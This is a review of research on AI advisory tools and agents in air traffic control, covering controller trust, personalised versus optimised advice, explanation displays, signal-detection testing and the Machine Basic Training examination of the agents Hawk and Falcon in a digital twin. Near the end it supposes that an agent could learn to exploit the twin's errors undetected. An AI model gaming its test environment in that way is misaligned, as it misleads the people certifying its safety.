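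The controllers looked less consistent when the researchers compared their solutions more closely. Of the 14, seven always sent the aircraft they turned first behind the other aircraft, and four always sent it in front. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right, and none always turned the same one to the left. A replay can therefore match a controller's general approach but still propose turning an aircraft the controller would leave alone today. This could explain many of the rejections at Shannon.

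The controllers did not always describe their own habits correctly either. Seven consistently left the same aircraft passing behind the other, but in the questionnaire nobody said they would solve the conflict that way, and four said they preferred the opposite. A tool's model of a controller's style could therefore differ depending on whether it was based on the controller's answers or on their observed decisions.

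Another possible cause was bias against machines. Five experienced controllers received advice that researchers attributed sometimes to another controller and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. The researchers had told them that every proposal would solve the conflict, so accepting everything was a reasonable strategy. Two participants said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. The controllers rated the supposed human's advice 6.6% higher for safety and 19% higher for similarity to their own solutions, although the advice from both sources was identical. If these controllers were biased against machines, the bias affected their ratings more than their decisions.

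An experiment with the nine trainees tested the third possible cause, that the display had not made the advice clear enough. They used either the Shannon ring or a richer version that showed safe headings at every possible speed. They found the reasons for a solution easier to understand with the richer display, but accepted the same share of proposals with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, a separate paper on the trainees, reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

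### Personal, average and optimised advice

Replays work only for conflicts the controller has already solved. A later project, MAHALO, tried to generate advice in a controller's style and also varied how much the display explained. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues report that 20 controllers took part in a simulation in December 2021 and January 2022, and 16 in another that spring. In the later results paper, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report 34 participants. Two had faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

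Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. A neural network could not learn these reliably from so few examples, so the researchers constructed the advice from patterns they found in each person's solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions together.
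- Optimised advice came from a program that learned by trial and error to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short. It ignored the controllers' habits.

The display also came in three versions. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The most detailed added a short text that explained the solution and gave the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

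Several weeks later, the controllers supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading when it found a conflict. They could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees or change it completely. They worked through all nine combinations of advice and display on each of two conflicts, A and B, for a total of 18 runs.

Rating scales differ from person to person, so Westin and colleagues standardised the ratings and did not report simple averages. Their test statistics still allow an estimate of the strength of the effect. Each controller's average rating varied across the three kinds of advice, and the third column below gives the share of that variation explained by a preference common to the controllers. The last column gives how much, on average, controllers altered the passing distance the advice aimed for, in nautical miles.

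| Conflict | Advice with the highest agreement | Variation explained | Change to personal / group / optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | 34% | 1.62 / 1.52 / 0.54 |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | – | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | 53% | 0.70 / 1.45 / 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | 61% | Optimised changed most |

The kind of advice clearly affected what controllers thought and did, but not always in the expected direction. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advice to the advice meant to match their own style, and even rated it closer to what they would have done. Either the personal advice had not captured their style, or they called advice similar when they liked it.

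The optimised advice also differed between the two simulations. In Italy, it came early and let the aircraft pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came later and had a target of more than 10. Westin and colleagues therefore split the controllers in each simulation into halves by how close their usual passing distance was to the program's target. In the second Swedish conflict with the most detailed display, the half closer to the target typically changed the distance by 1.05 nautical miles and the other half by 3.24. In the second Italian conflict, the figures were 0 and 2.57.

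This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of the split after seeing the data, and each half contained only seven or nine people. If they compared the halves on every measure, display and conflict, they ran 84 tests, and about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant results, one of them in the opposite direction. The preferred distance probably matters, but these results do not show how much.

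The amount of explanation had no overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded slightly worse with more explanation. In one of the four cases, more explanation increased agreement with group advice but reduced agreement with the other two kinds.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew design guidelines from the project and concluded that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing. This gives too little weight to the fact that controllers do not know in advance whether the system is doing the right thing. They also give a narrower and sounder guideline, which is to concentrate explanations on cases where the controller disagrees with the system or does not understand its advice.

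### A solution, a heat map or a storyboard

The ARTIMATION project compared a solution shown alone with two explanations that were more ambitious. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 21 participants were 10 students near the end of their training and 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search similar to Falcon's.

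The "black box" display showed the chosen paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the program had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution step by step and what would be needed if the controller waited. It could also include a less efficient alternative.

In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. Half a minute would be a long time to study one proposal in a busy sector, but participants still understood the bare solution significantly better than the storyboard, and they found it more acceptable than either explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

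| Understanding of how the advice came about, from 1 to 5 | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

These averages come from the paper's text. Its tables may instead describe an earlier trial, reported in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022). That trial had nine participants, and nearly all the scores in the tables are exact ninths, as averages across nine people would be.

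In the interviews, all 11 experts preferred the solution without an explanation. Among the students, six preferred it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. But when Hurter and colleagues measured brain activity that they associate with acceptance, students responded best to the heat map and experts to the storyboard. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that participants were more receptive to the explanations than their stated preferences suggest.

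The experts objected that working out what the tool meant could take time and make them lose track of the traffic, and that the heat map covered information on the radar. The program also tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes spread a delay over several flights so that no single flight was delayed too much. A map of safe and unsafe paths could not settle that disagreement, because both solutions were safe.

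Students trusted the advice more than experts did and were more likely to start doubting themselves when it differed from their own solution. Some participants warned against introducing such tools too early in training, because trainees might copy the machine before developing their own methods.

The participants drew their solutions only after seeing the machine's, so the drawings could have shown whether an explanation led them towards the machine's advice or helped them improve on it. But the published results consist of ratings, brain measurements and interviews, which are better evidence of what participants thought of the displays than of what the displays led them to do.

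### Explanations in training and in operation

The TAPAS project studied when controllers and traffic managers need explanations. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two three-day trials in Spain that used recorded traffic from 2019. Traffic managers planned for the following day in one trial, while controllers in the other worked high-altitude sectors near Madrid, with people playing the pilots.

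The traffic managers had a tool that delayed flights or limited their levels to avoid overloading sectors. It could show each step of the calculation and a decision tree for each flight. They found this too detailed for daily work but thought it would help in training and certification. They preferred to see the effect on a whole sector, such as how much delay a proposal would save. They said they already trust EUROCONTROL's program for assigning delays because it does what it is meant to do, even though they cannot see how it works.

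The controllers' tool predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and updated every 30 seconds. It listed each conflict and ranked the possible clearances, but did not separately explain the ranking. The controllers said this was enough. Most wanted only the two call signs, the time to the conflict, the predicted distance, the best solution and the point at which the aircraft could return to its route. They preferred to see a single solution, with the option to look for others.

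When the controllers disagreed with a clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Two of the Swedish controllers had admitted something similar in 2015. Controllers may distinguish between advice they would have chosen and advice that is good enough, and a simple "accept" button does not record the difference.

Valle and colleagues conclude that explanations belong mainly in training, where users wanted them until they understood the tool's approach. This is a reasonable reading of what participants said, but the paper reports no number of participants and no comparison group that trained without explanations. It therefore shows when users want explanations, but not whether receiving them in training improves later decisions.

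### Why explanations made so little difference

The experts in ARTIMATION disliked how long explanations took. In the earlier example of checking times, 15 seconds of reading was enough to cancel the time the advice saved, and a storyboard could easily take longer than that.

The explanations also didn't always cover what controllers wanted to know, which was whether a solution was safe and why it was better than their own. The heat map showed where the program had found safe paths, and the storyboard could show a less efficient alternative that the program had chosen, but neither necessarily addressed the solution the controller had in mind. Controllers at the Malmö trials in November 2025 still asked for a way to try out their own solutions.

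When a conflict involves only two aircraft, an experienced controller may see the reason for the advice at once. Most ARTIMATION participants thought advice on such conflicts was not useful at all. MAHALO's conflicts also involved two aircraft, and each controller met the same two conflicts nine times, so there was probably less to explain each time. Controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues likewise saw little need for reasons when they already agreed with the advice.

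An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Telling controllers that two aircraft will pass 7 nautical miles apart may reassure someone who normally leaves 7 and worry someone who normally leaves 10. If acceptance rises from 60% to 75% in one half of a group and falls to 45% in the other, the average is still 60%. MAHALO's results show signs of this pattern, since controllers who preferred a different distance generally became more critical as the display showed more information. In that case, the explanation would have worked, because it helped people see what they were agreeing to.

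Finally, the experiments were small. With 18 controllers, a simple comparison of two displays has only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). MAHALO found no overall effect of transparency, which makes a large benefit unlikely in its particular task, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

In Hamm's 2026 study, explanations improved understanding considerably but raised trust only a little. The participants judged an agent's behaviour without having to control a sector, so the result applies better to training than to live control.

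### Accepting advice and judging it

A high acceptance rate counted as a success in most of these experiments, but it does not show that controllers' trust is calibrated. At Shannon, every proposal was safe, so a controller who accepted all of them without looking would have scored 100%.

Acceptance and calibration can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound and 10 are unsafe. Controllers examine each proposal closely when the tool's style is unfamiliar, and less closely when it imitates their own.

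| | Unfamiliar style | Familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 54 of 90 (60%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Unsafe proposals accepted | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All proposals accepted | 55 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 63 | 76 |

Controllers accept more proposals from the familiar tool and, because sound proposals are so common, also make more correct decisions with it. But they accept six unsafe proposals instead of one. The difference between their acceptance rates for sound and unsafe proposals is a better measure of their judgement. It is 50 percentage points with the unfamiliar tool and 20 with the familiar one. An experiment with only sound proposals would show the rise in acceptance from 60% to 80%, but not the increase in unsafe proposals accepted.

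None of the conformance studies measured how often controllers accept unsafe advice that matches their own style, so the danger in this example is a hypothesis. But Westin warns in the thesis that imitating people can raise their acceptance of a system and their trust in it, regardless of how well it performs.

Controllers can be right to reject a sound proposal. Stopping BAW123 at flight level 310 may be safe, for example, but if the controller can turn AEU666 with less delay to both aircraft, rejecting the advice is good judgement. Researchers therefore need to know what the controller did instead. MAHALO recorded this by measuring how far people changed the passing distance.

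TAPAS came closest to testing judgement directly. In some runs, the conflict tool malfunctioned while it was issuing clearances by itself, and the controllers noticed the fault and took over every time. But they were fully practised and had used the tool for a few days at most. They doubted they would do as well after a long period of mostly monitoring.

### Familiar advice as a second opinion

A tool can save time by proposing what the controller would have done anyway. In the earlier worked example, a controller with 16 aircraft meets nearly 28 conflicts an hour. If the rejection rate fell from 43.4% to 25%, as it did at Shannon, and the controller spent 40 seconds on fresh work after each rejection, the average saving would be 7.4 seconds per conflict. Adding the one second per conflict saved by faster responses brings the total to just under four minutes an hour. Shannon's controllers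 had little to do besides resolving conflicts, so the figure could be different in a real sector.

A tool that imitates a controller's style is less useful for catching that controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller chooses an unsafe solution in one conflict out of 100, and a separate program does the same but on unrelated occasions. Both would be wrong in about one conflict out of 10,000. In nearly all the conflicts where the controller chose an unsafe solution, the program would disagree, which would give the controller a reason to look again. A program that had also learned the controller's mistakes could be wrong at the same time in as many as one conflict out of 100, and the controller would take its agreement as confirmation.

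For example, a controller may often clear aircraft to climb without ensuring that they will stay separated. They usually do, so the recordings show no obvious failure, and a program trained on them would learn the same habit.

Designers could reduce this risk by testing each solution first and using the controller's preferences only to choose among the safe ones. In the thesis, Westin distinguishes between copying a person's solution and copying how they weigh the options. MAHALO's results suggest the distance at which aircraft pass as one preference, which would be fairly easy to include. A controller could set it to 8 nautical miles, and the program would look for the most efficient solution that leaves at least that much room, without copying all of the controller's habits.

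### Why conformance may suit a new tool best

In their 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues write that controllers will not trust a new tool until they have used it, but may not use it until they trust it. The researchers propose that the tool start with advice that closely follows each controller's style, then gradually introduce solutions better than the controller's own as the controller comes to rely on it.

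There is a good case for the first half of this plan. A controller who is new to the tool can mistake an unfamiliar but safe solution for an error. Familiar advice is easier to check, so controllers are less likely to spend their early time with the tool examining its advice at length and rejecting it.

The second half is riskier because controllers who have spent weeks receiving their own solutions may have learned to give them only a glance. If the tool's style then changes without notice, they will bring that habit to advice that needs more checking. The provider would have to announce the change. Explanations should also be most useful at this point, because the tool's solutions start to differ from the controller's. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system be able to explain why its solution is better when it goes against a controller's preference.

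Keeping the personal style permanently has other drawbacks. Cocchioni and colleagues note that imitating individuals could make the whole system less efficient. Controllers also take over traffic from each other at the end of a shift. If one habitually turns aircraft behind others and the next turns them in front, a personal tool would reinforce both habits, and the second controller would inherit half-finished solutions they would not have chosen. Westin points out that training tries to make working styles more alike for this reason.

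A tool personalized to one controller also needs a consistent style to copy. The experienced controllers in the Swedish study were more consistent than the trainees, who may still be changing their methods. A tool that learned from a trainee could keep proposing mistakes that an instructor has since corrected.

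## How trust and competence are tested before use

Before controllers use an AI system's advice in an operations room, the provider has to test whether the system is competent and whether controllers trust it as much as its competence warrants. Experts can judge competence by watching the system control simulated traffic. Testing trust requires controllers to work with the system, including when it is wrong. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, because controllers may ignore a competent system or follow a poor one.

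### Asking controllers

EUROCONTROL developed a trust questionnaire in its SHAPE project (Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European Air Traffic Management). Controllers think back over a working period and rate how often six statements were true of a system, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The statements include that the system was reliable, accurate and understandable, and that the controller felt confident working with it. The average of the six ratings is the trust index.

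The questionnaire takes about a minute, so researchers can repeat it after every simulation and see whether trust falls after a fault. But it asks about the system as a whole, so a controller who rates the system's accuracy highly may be thinking mainly of level traffic. One of the six statements is that the system was useful, which is closer to acceptance than to trust. The index also has no correct value, so researchers can't tell whether 4.5 out of 6 is too much trust in a tool whose proposals are right 84% of the time.

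Researchers could ask a controller to predict, for example, how many of the tool's next 20 proposals for climbing aircraft will be sound, and then count how many are. If the controller expects 18 and only 14 are sound, the controller overtrusts the tool in that kind of traffic. However, the question itself may prompt the controller to think about climbing aircraft separately for the first time.

Thinking aloud, which Procter and colleagues used with the experimental agents Hawk and Falcon, also reveals why controllers trust or distrust an agent. It works best when controllers only watch, because a controller working live traffic needs to talk to pilots.

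### Recording what controllers do

Behavioural measures do not depend on what controllers say about themselves, but each can mislead.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The share of proposals the controller accepts | It is the same for proposals the controller examined and those he or she did not |
| Response time | Seconds from the proposal to the decision | A quick answer may mean no check, or that the controller had already solved the conflict |
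| Checking | Whether the controller tries out the clearance or displays the planned path first | A controller with a good picture of the traffic may not need to |
| Gaze | Which aircraft the controller's eyes rested on before the decision | People can look at an aircraft without taking in its level, or may have looked a minute earlier |

Several measures together give more convincing evidence of whether a controller checked a machine's proposal than any one alone. Suppose the machine proposes stopping BAW123 at flight level 310 while a third aircraft is descending through that level. A controller who accepts after two seconds, displays no further information, and has not looked at the third aircraft since it entered the sector is unlikely to have checked the proposal.

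To use gaze in this way, researchers need a list of the aircraft that matter to each proposal. Other controllers should draw it up beforehand, because a list taken from the machine would omit any aircraft the machine had missed, and researchers most need to study those cases.

### Giving wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can test controllers' judgement directly by mixing wrong proposals with right ones. In the invented example below, two controllers each receive 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong.

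| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right proposals rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 16 | 4 |
| All proposals accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

Controllers A and B both accept 80% of the tool's proposals, which matches how often the tool is right. But A accepts 95% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones, while B accepts 80% of each, so B's decisions don't depend on whether the advice is good. For every 100 proposals, B would have made more correct decisions by accepting them all, but would also have accepted four more wrong ones.

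Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, summarises the difference in a single number:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right proposals accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5, and for B it is zero. d′ is useful because it measures the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from a general willingness to accept advice. If A became more cautious, both acceptance rates would fall, but d′ could stay the same.

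The wrong proposals have to be plausible. Proposing level 320 for BAW123 when AEU666 is already there would test little more than whether the controller was paying attention. A better test is to propose a level that is free now but that another aircraft will soon need, or a climb that works only if the pilot responds at once. These faults test different things, so a controller who catches one may still miss the other.

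Deciding how often the tool should be wrong in a test is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that controllers accept fewer than one wrong proposal in ten, researchers would need 29 wrong proposals, with none accepted. If the test matched a real tool that was wrong once in 1,000 proposals, it would need about 29,000 proposals, or more than 1,000 hours at 28 conflicts an hour. With a test tool that was wrong once in ten, it would take about ten hours. But controllers would soon learn that the test tool was often wrong, and would probably check it more closely than they would check the real one.

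A compromise is to give each controller a long run of good advice followed by a single wrong proposal, and to recruit at least 29 controllers, which few air traffic control experiments have done. The controllers should also face the same conflict without advice, as in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with an inaccurate tool.

A 1990s study of flight planning suggests why such trials are needed. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy gave airline pilots and dispatchers a tool that sometimes proposed a poor route because it ignored uncertainty in the weather forecast. People who saw the tool's route at the start were more likely to choose it than people who had to sketch their own. These professionals had more time than a controller does.

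### An examination for machines

Carvell and colleagues tested whether AI agents deserve trust by giving them the first simulator examination that trainee controllers take at NATS. They call this framework Machine Basic Training.

The course for human trainees lasts five months. They study subjects such as weather, law and aircraft performance in the classroom, and work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor. The exercises are set in Medway, a fictional sector, and people play the pilots over a voice link. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling (the technique of climbing, descending and turning aircraft), planning, coordination, communication and human factors (which include how trainees respond to their own mistakes).

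British regulations set what the course must cover, and 39 of its objectives can come up in a practical test. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of these objectives a machine should meet. They kept those on safety, controlling, planning and coordination and left out those on communication and human factors.

An agent can practise on the training exercises as often as its developers like, but the examination exercises are hidden from it. The examination works as follows:

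1. The agent controls three simulations of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
2. For each run, the instructor writes a report and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.
3. A certified assessor reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory overall. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.
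4. The candidate passes only if every competency is satisfactory.

This procedure relies on expert judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 replayed runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the grades at random, agreement never came near these values.

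The two figures express the same result, because for m instructors who all rank the same runs, the average Spearman correlation equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which gives 0.59 for eight instructors and a W of 0.64. The agreement is far better than chance, but one instructor could still rank a run well above where another would. Both statistics compare the order of the runs, not the level of the grades, so a strict instructor and a lenient one could agree perfectly. Carvell and colleagues report that a third statistic, which accounts for the level, gave a similar result.

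Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, which is the more important finding for testing machines. They did not seem to find the agents' unfamiliar style harder to judge.

### Two agents and three results

Falcon, which searches for the best plan, and Hawk, which follows rules, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August after its developers revised its rules.

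| Attempt | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit level. Hawk's first attempt had no such guarantee, and three aircraft missed their exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not instruct it to circle while descending. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

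The instructors' comments also helped improve Hawk's planning. In January, they saw short-term plans that did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers changed Hawk to find conflicts earlier and to move aircraft into position in advance. In August, the instructors noted that it did so, and that it used a safe initial level until a further one was certain to be free.

Hawk improved between attempts, but the improvement may overstate how well it would handle new traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe three assessment exercises, so both attempts probably used the same ones. Even if Hawk never practised on them, its developers had read detailed reports of what went wrong in them. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carried over.

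*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with Richard Cannon of NATS published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, gives a reason for one of the January failures. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. This was presumably Falcon, since Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power, not the agent's method, and expected to test the agent again later in the year. A controller needs the plan before the aircraft meet, so the limitation matters even if Cannon's diagnosis is right.

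Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk as close to a passing grade and write that current agents are nearing the proficiency of human controllers in routine scenarios. The first claim is fair if one counts competencies, but the one Hawk lacks is safety. The second goes well beyond the evidence, because neither agent has passed the examination, which trainees take at the end of their first course.

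### Why zero losses of separation did not earn a pass

Falcon had no losses of separation, but its assessor found several occasions when it left separation to chance. Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but its assessor listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk then tried to correct with heading instructions.

A simple calculation supports the instructors. The three half-hour runs total 90 minutes, and an agent that lost separation at random, twice an hour on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing them without a loss. A clean record in this examination therefore rules out only very poor agents, such as those that lose separation this often.

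The failures to ensure separation are more informative because they are more common. The agent had six in 90 minutes, or four an hour. If one in 1,000 of them ended in a loss of separation because a pilot was slow, the wind changed or the radio failed, the agent would lose separation about once every 250 hours, or roughly every 16 days in a sector open 16 hours a day.

A clearance that stays safe by itself protects against a controller forgetting to correct it later. It also protects against a radio failure, a pilot who responds slowly, or a failure of the agent itself. A machine that checks every aircraft every few seconds could perhaps leave a conflict for later and reliably return to it. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing part of the standard, but frequent checks would reduce only the risk of forgetting.

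### The digital twin

The agents took their examination in a digital twin, a computer copy of the airspace around London that reproduces real traffic. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can receive live data. Users choose one or more sectors for an agent to control, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin switches from replaying its flight to simulating it.

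The twin allows much longer tests than an examination room does. An agent would have to control traffic for 30,000 hours without a loss of separation to show with 95% confidence that it loses separation less than once in 10,000 hours. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so this would take about 25 days on one machine. No instructor could watch all 30,000 hours, so the twin would need to detect unsafe control automatically. It already calculates indicators of assured safety, and Carvell and colleagues are trying to develop numerical measures that match instructors' judgement.

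The results would be only as good as the simulated flights. Pepper and colleagues tested these on descending Boeing 737-800s. The 737-800 was the most common aircraft in the area, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict. They compared the twin's best single prediction with a standard performance model's over one week in July 2019. The twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model.

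That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would exceed the vertical separation minimum. The twin therefore also generates a range of possible flights for each aircraft. For the time needed to complete the descent, the simulated and real ranges differed by 31.8 seconds on average. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are hard to interpret. Nobody has yet decided how small they must be for a safety test.

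The trainee exercises use a different part of the twin, which copies the college's simulator. To test it, Carvell and colleagues replayed clearances from trainees' examinations and compared the aircraft's paths. Instructors thought errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts. In each of the three examination exercises, between 92% and 100% of the aircraft met both limits, and the team checked the others by hand.

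The examination therefore matches the college simulator, but not necessarily real traffic. Carvell and colleagues plan to add exercises in which aircraft vary as real ones do. The developers can also adjust the wind, or switch it off for an agent that cannot handle it.

### Trials on real traffic

Project Bluebird planned to go further in 2026 with a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data but cannot affect real flights. According to Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*, data flow one way from the control centre at Swanwick to the digital twin, where the agent instructs digital copies of the aircraft. Researchers then compare its performance with that of the controllers handling the real ones.

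In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled London Middle Sector while human controllers worked the sector above it and commented on the agent's actions. The Turing Institute called the results promising but gave no figures. The controllers also pointed out mistakes in the digital twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

A shadow trial avoids any risk to passengers, but its results are hard to interpret. Suppose the controller stops BAW123 at level 310, while the agent turns AEU666 and lets BAW123 climb. Within minutes, the real and digital aircraft are in different places and face different conflicts. Comparing single clearances no longer makes sense, so researchers would have to compare whole periods of control.

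If the twin replays traffic in neighbouring sectors from real data, the controllers there cannot react to the agent. When the agent delivers an aircraft late or at an awkward level, nobody objects or has to slow the next arrival. Having people control the neighbouring sectors, as in the earlier trial, solves this but requires more controllers. A shadow trial also tests the agent but not the controllers' trust in it, because nobody depends on it.

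No results from the shadow trial or a third examination round appear to have been published by early October 2026. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two prizes for Project Bluebird but no trial results. However, NATS (2026) announced in January that it had used BLADE, a platform based on the twin, to assess people applying to become trainee controllers.

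Kent and colleagues intend to put Mallard, their agent that simulates each plan before acting, through Machine Basic Training as well. Their version of the assessment covers interpretability alongside safety, planning and coordination. Instructors would judge whether Mallard's decisions form a logical sequence and whether it uses standard phrases.

### What a trainee's examination leaves out

A trainee who passes the Basic course is still far from controlling real aircraft, and must complete more training and then qualify on a particular sector. The course examination works as a first filter because examiners know enough about people in general to make assumptions that would be unsafe for a machine. They can assume that someone who handles two crossing aircraft well at level 310 will do the same at level 330, and will recognise a pilot's emergency call without having practised that exact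 case.

Three half-hour exercises cannot include many emergencies. The twin can simulate a radio failure, a loss of cabin pressure or an aircraft that enters the airspace without permission, but Pepper and colleagues still have to set up each case manually. Until they automate this, as they plan to, agents will be tested on few emergencies, and only on kinds that someone thought of in advance.

A tired or distracted controller makes a mistake in one sector, but an agent with a faulty rule will repeat its mistake wherever the same situation arises, perhaps in several sectors at once. Its developers can, however, correct every copy at the same time. A learned agent may also respond very differently to two situations that look alike to a person. Testers could look for this by running the same exercise hundreds of times with small changes to the aircraft's speeds and positions. This would be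 pointless with a human trainee, who would remember the exercise.

The agents send their clearances to the simulator as text, so they do not have to speak clearly, use the correct phrases or notice when a pilot reads back the wrong level. The simulator also lets them send several clearances at once, while a controller on the radio must give them one at a time. If each exchange takes ten seconds, six clearances occupy the frequency for a minute. A plan that depends on giving all six at once would fail on a real frequency, although data links could remove some of this difficulty.

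In the examination, agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed beforehand, and the agents do not have to negotiate with another controller to resolve a conflict. Such exchanges make up much of the real job. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers take more shortcuts with an experienced colleague whose style they know. With a newly qualified colleague, they work more cautiously and make their intentions more explicit. An agent that behaved the same way towards everyone could pass the examination and still be difficult for controllers in neighbouring sectors to work with.

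The examination is still a reasonable test despite these gaps. An agent that cannot ensure separation in 90 minutes of hand-made exercises is not ready for anything harder, and the examination showed this with little effort. But a pass would be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a trainee. Carvell and colleagues present the framework as a foundation for assessing agents, not as approval to use them.

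### What regulators ask to see

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA sets out the evidence it expects for machine-learning systems that advise people or act under their supervision. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system should work and to show that their data cover those conditions. They must test the system on data not used to develop it, and show that small disturbances in its inputs do not disrupt its output. Once the system is in service, they must collect data to check that it remains safe.

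Other objectives concern users. The system should explain its results, warn users when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and help the user and the machine share an understanding of the situation. Developers also have to assess whether users could lose their skills, and address that risk through training.

Machine Basic Training would cover only part of this, because it gives expert evidence about how an agent performs in set exercises but not about data, users or operation outside the intended conditions. EASA does not set a trust score that controllers must reach, which is sensible because a high score could mean overtrust.

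In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first rule proposal on AI. It turns much of the guidance into draft specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, with accepted ways to comply. These are general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation.

The American document that deals most directly with controllers is *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in FAA Systems*, which Philip Smith, Emilie Roth and colleagues wrote for the FAA in 2025. It is guidance, not a rule. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among the works that warn that people lose skills when they only supervise. A provider that took this warning seriously would test how well controllers take over from an agent on the first day and again after months of supervising it.

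According to Pepper and colleagues, regulators have published high-level principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but no detailed standards for learned models or digital twins. It is also unclear whether developers should prove the safety of a digital twin and the agent trained in it separately or together. The agent may have learned to exploit the twin's errors, and a test in the same twin would not reveal this.

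Test results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Hawk's developers changed its rules between January and August 2025, and the instructors had to examine it again. An operational agent would also need updates, and each one could affect how it controls traffic and what controllers have learned to expect from it. Procter and Rouncefield recommend continuous monitoring after introduction. A provider would still have to decide how large a change requires a new examination, and whether controllers need another trial that includes wrong advice before they use the new version.

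## How controllers learn when to rely on a tool

Tests before a tool enters service can show how often it is wrong. Controllers also need to know when it is likely to be wrong, and they learn much of that at work. As part of Project Bluebird, Procter and Rouncefield studied how British controllers learn this about the tools they already have.

### Fieldwork in the operations room

For their 2025 paper, Procter and Rouncefield used ethnography, in which researchers observe people at their ordinary work and talk to them about it. This method can reveal habits that people take for granted and might not mention in a questionnaire. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, which they recorded, transcribed and analysed for common themes.

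The only previous study of this kind in British air traffic control dates from 1992, when controllers worked with radar and paper flight strips. Trust in technology did not emerge as a significant issue then, perhaps because paper strips record what controllers have decided but predict nothing, which leaves little to trust or distrust.

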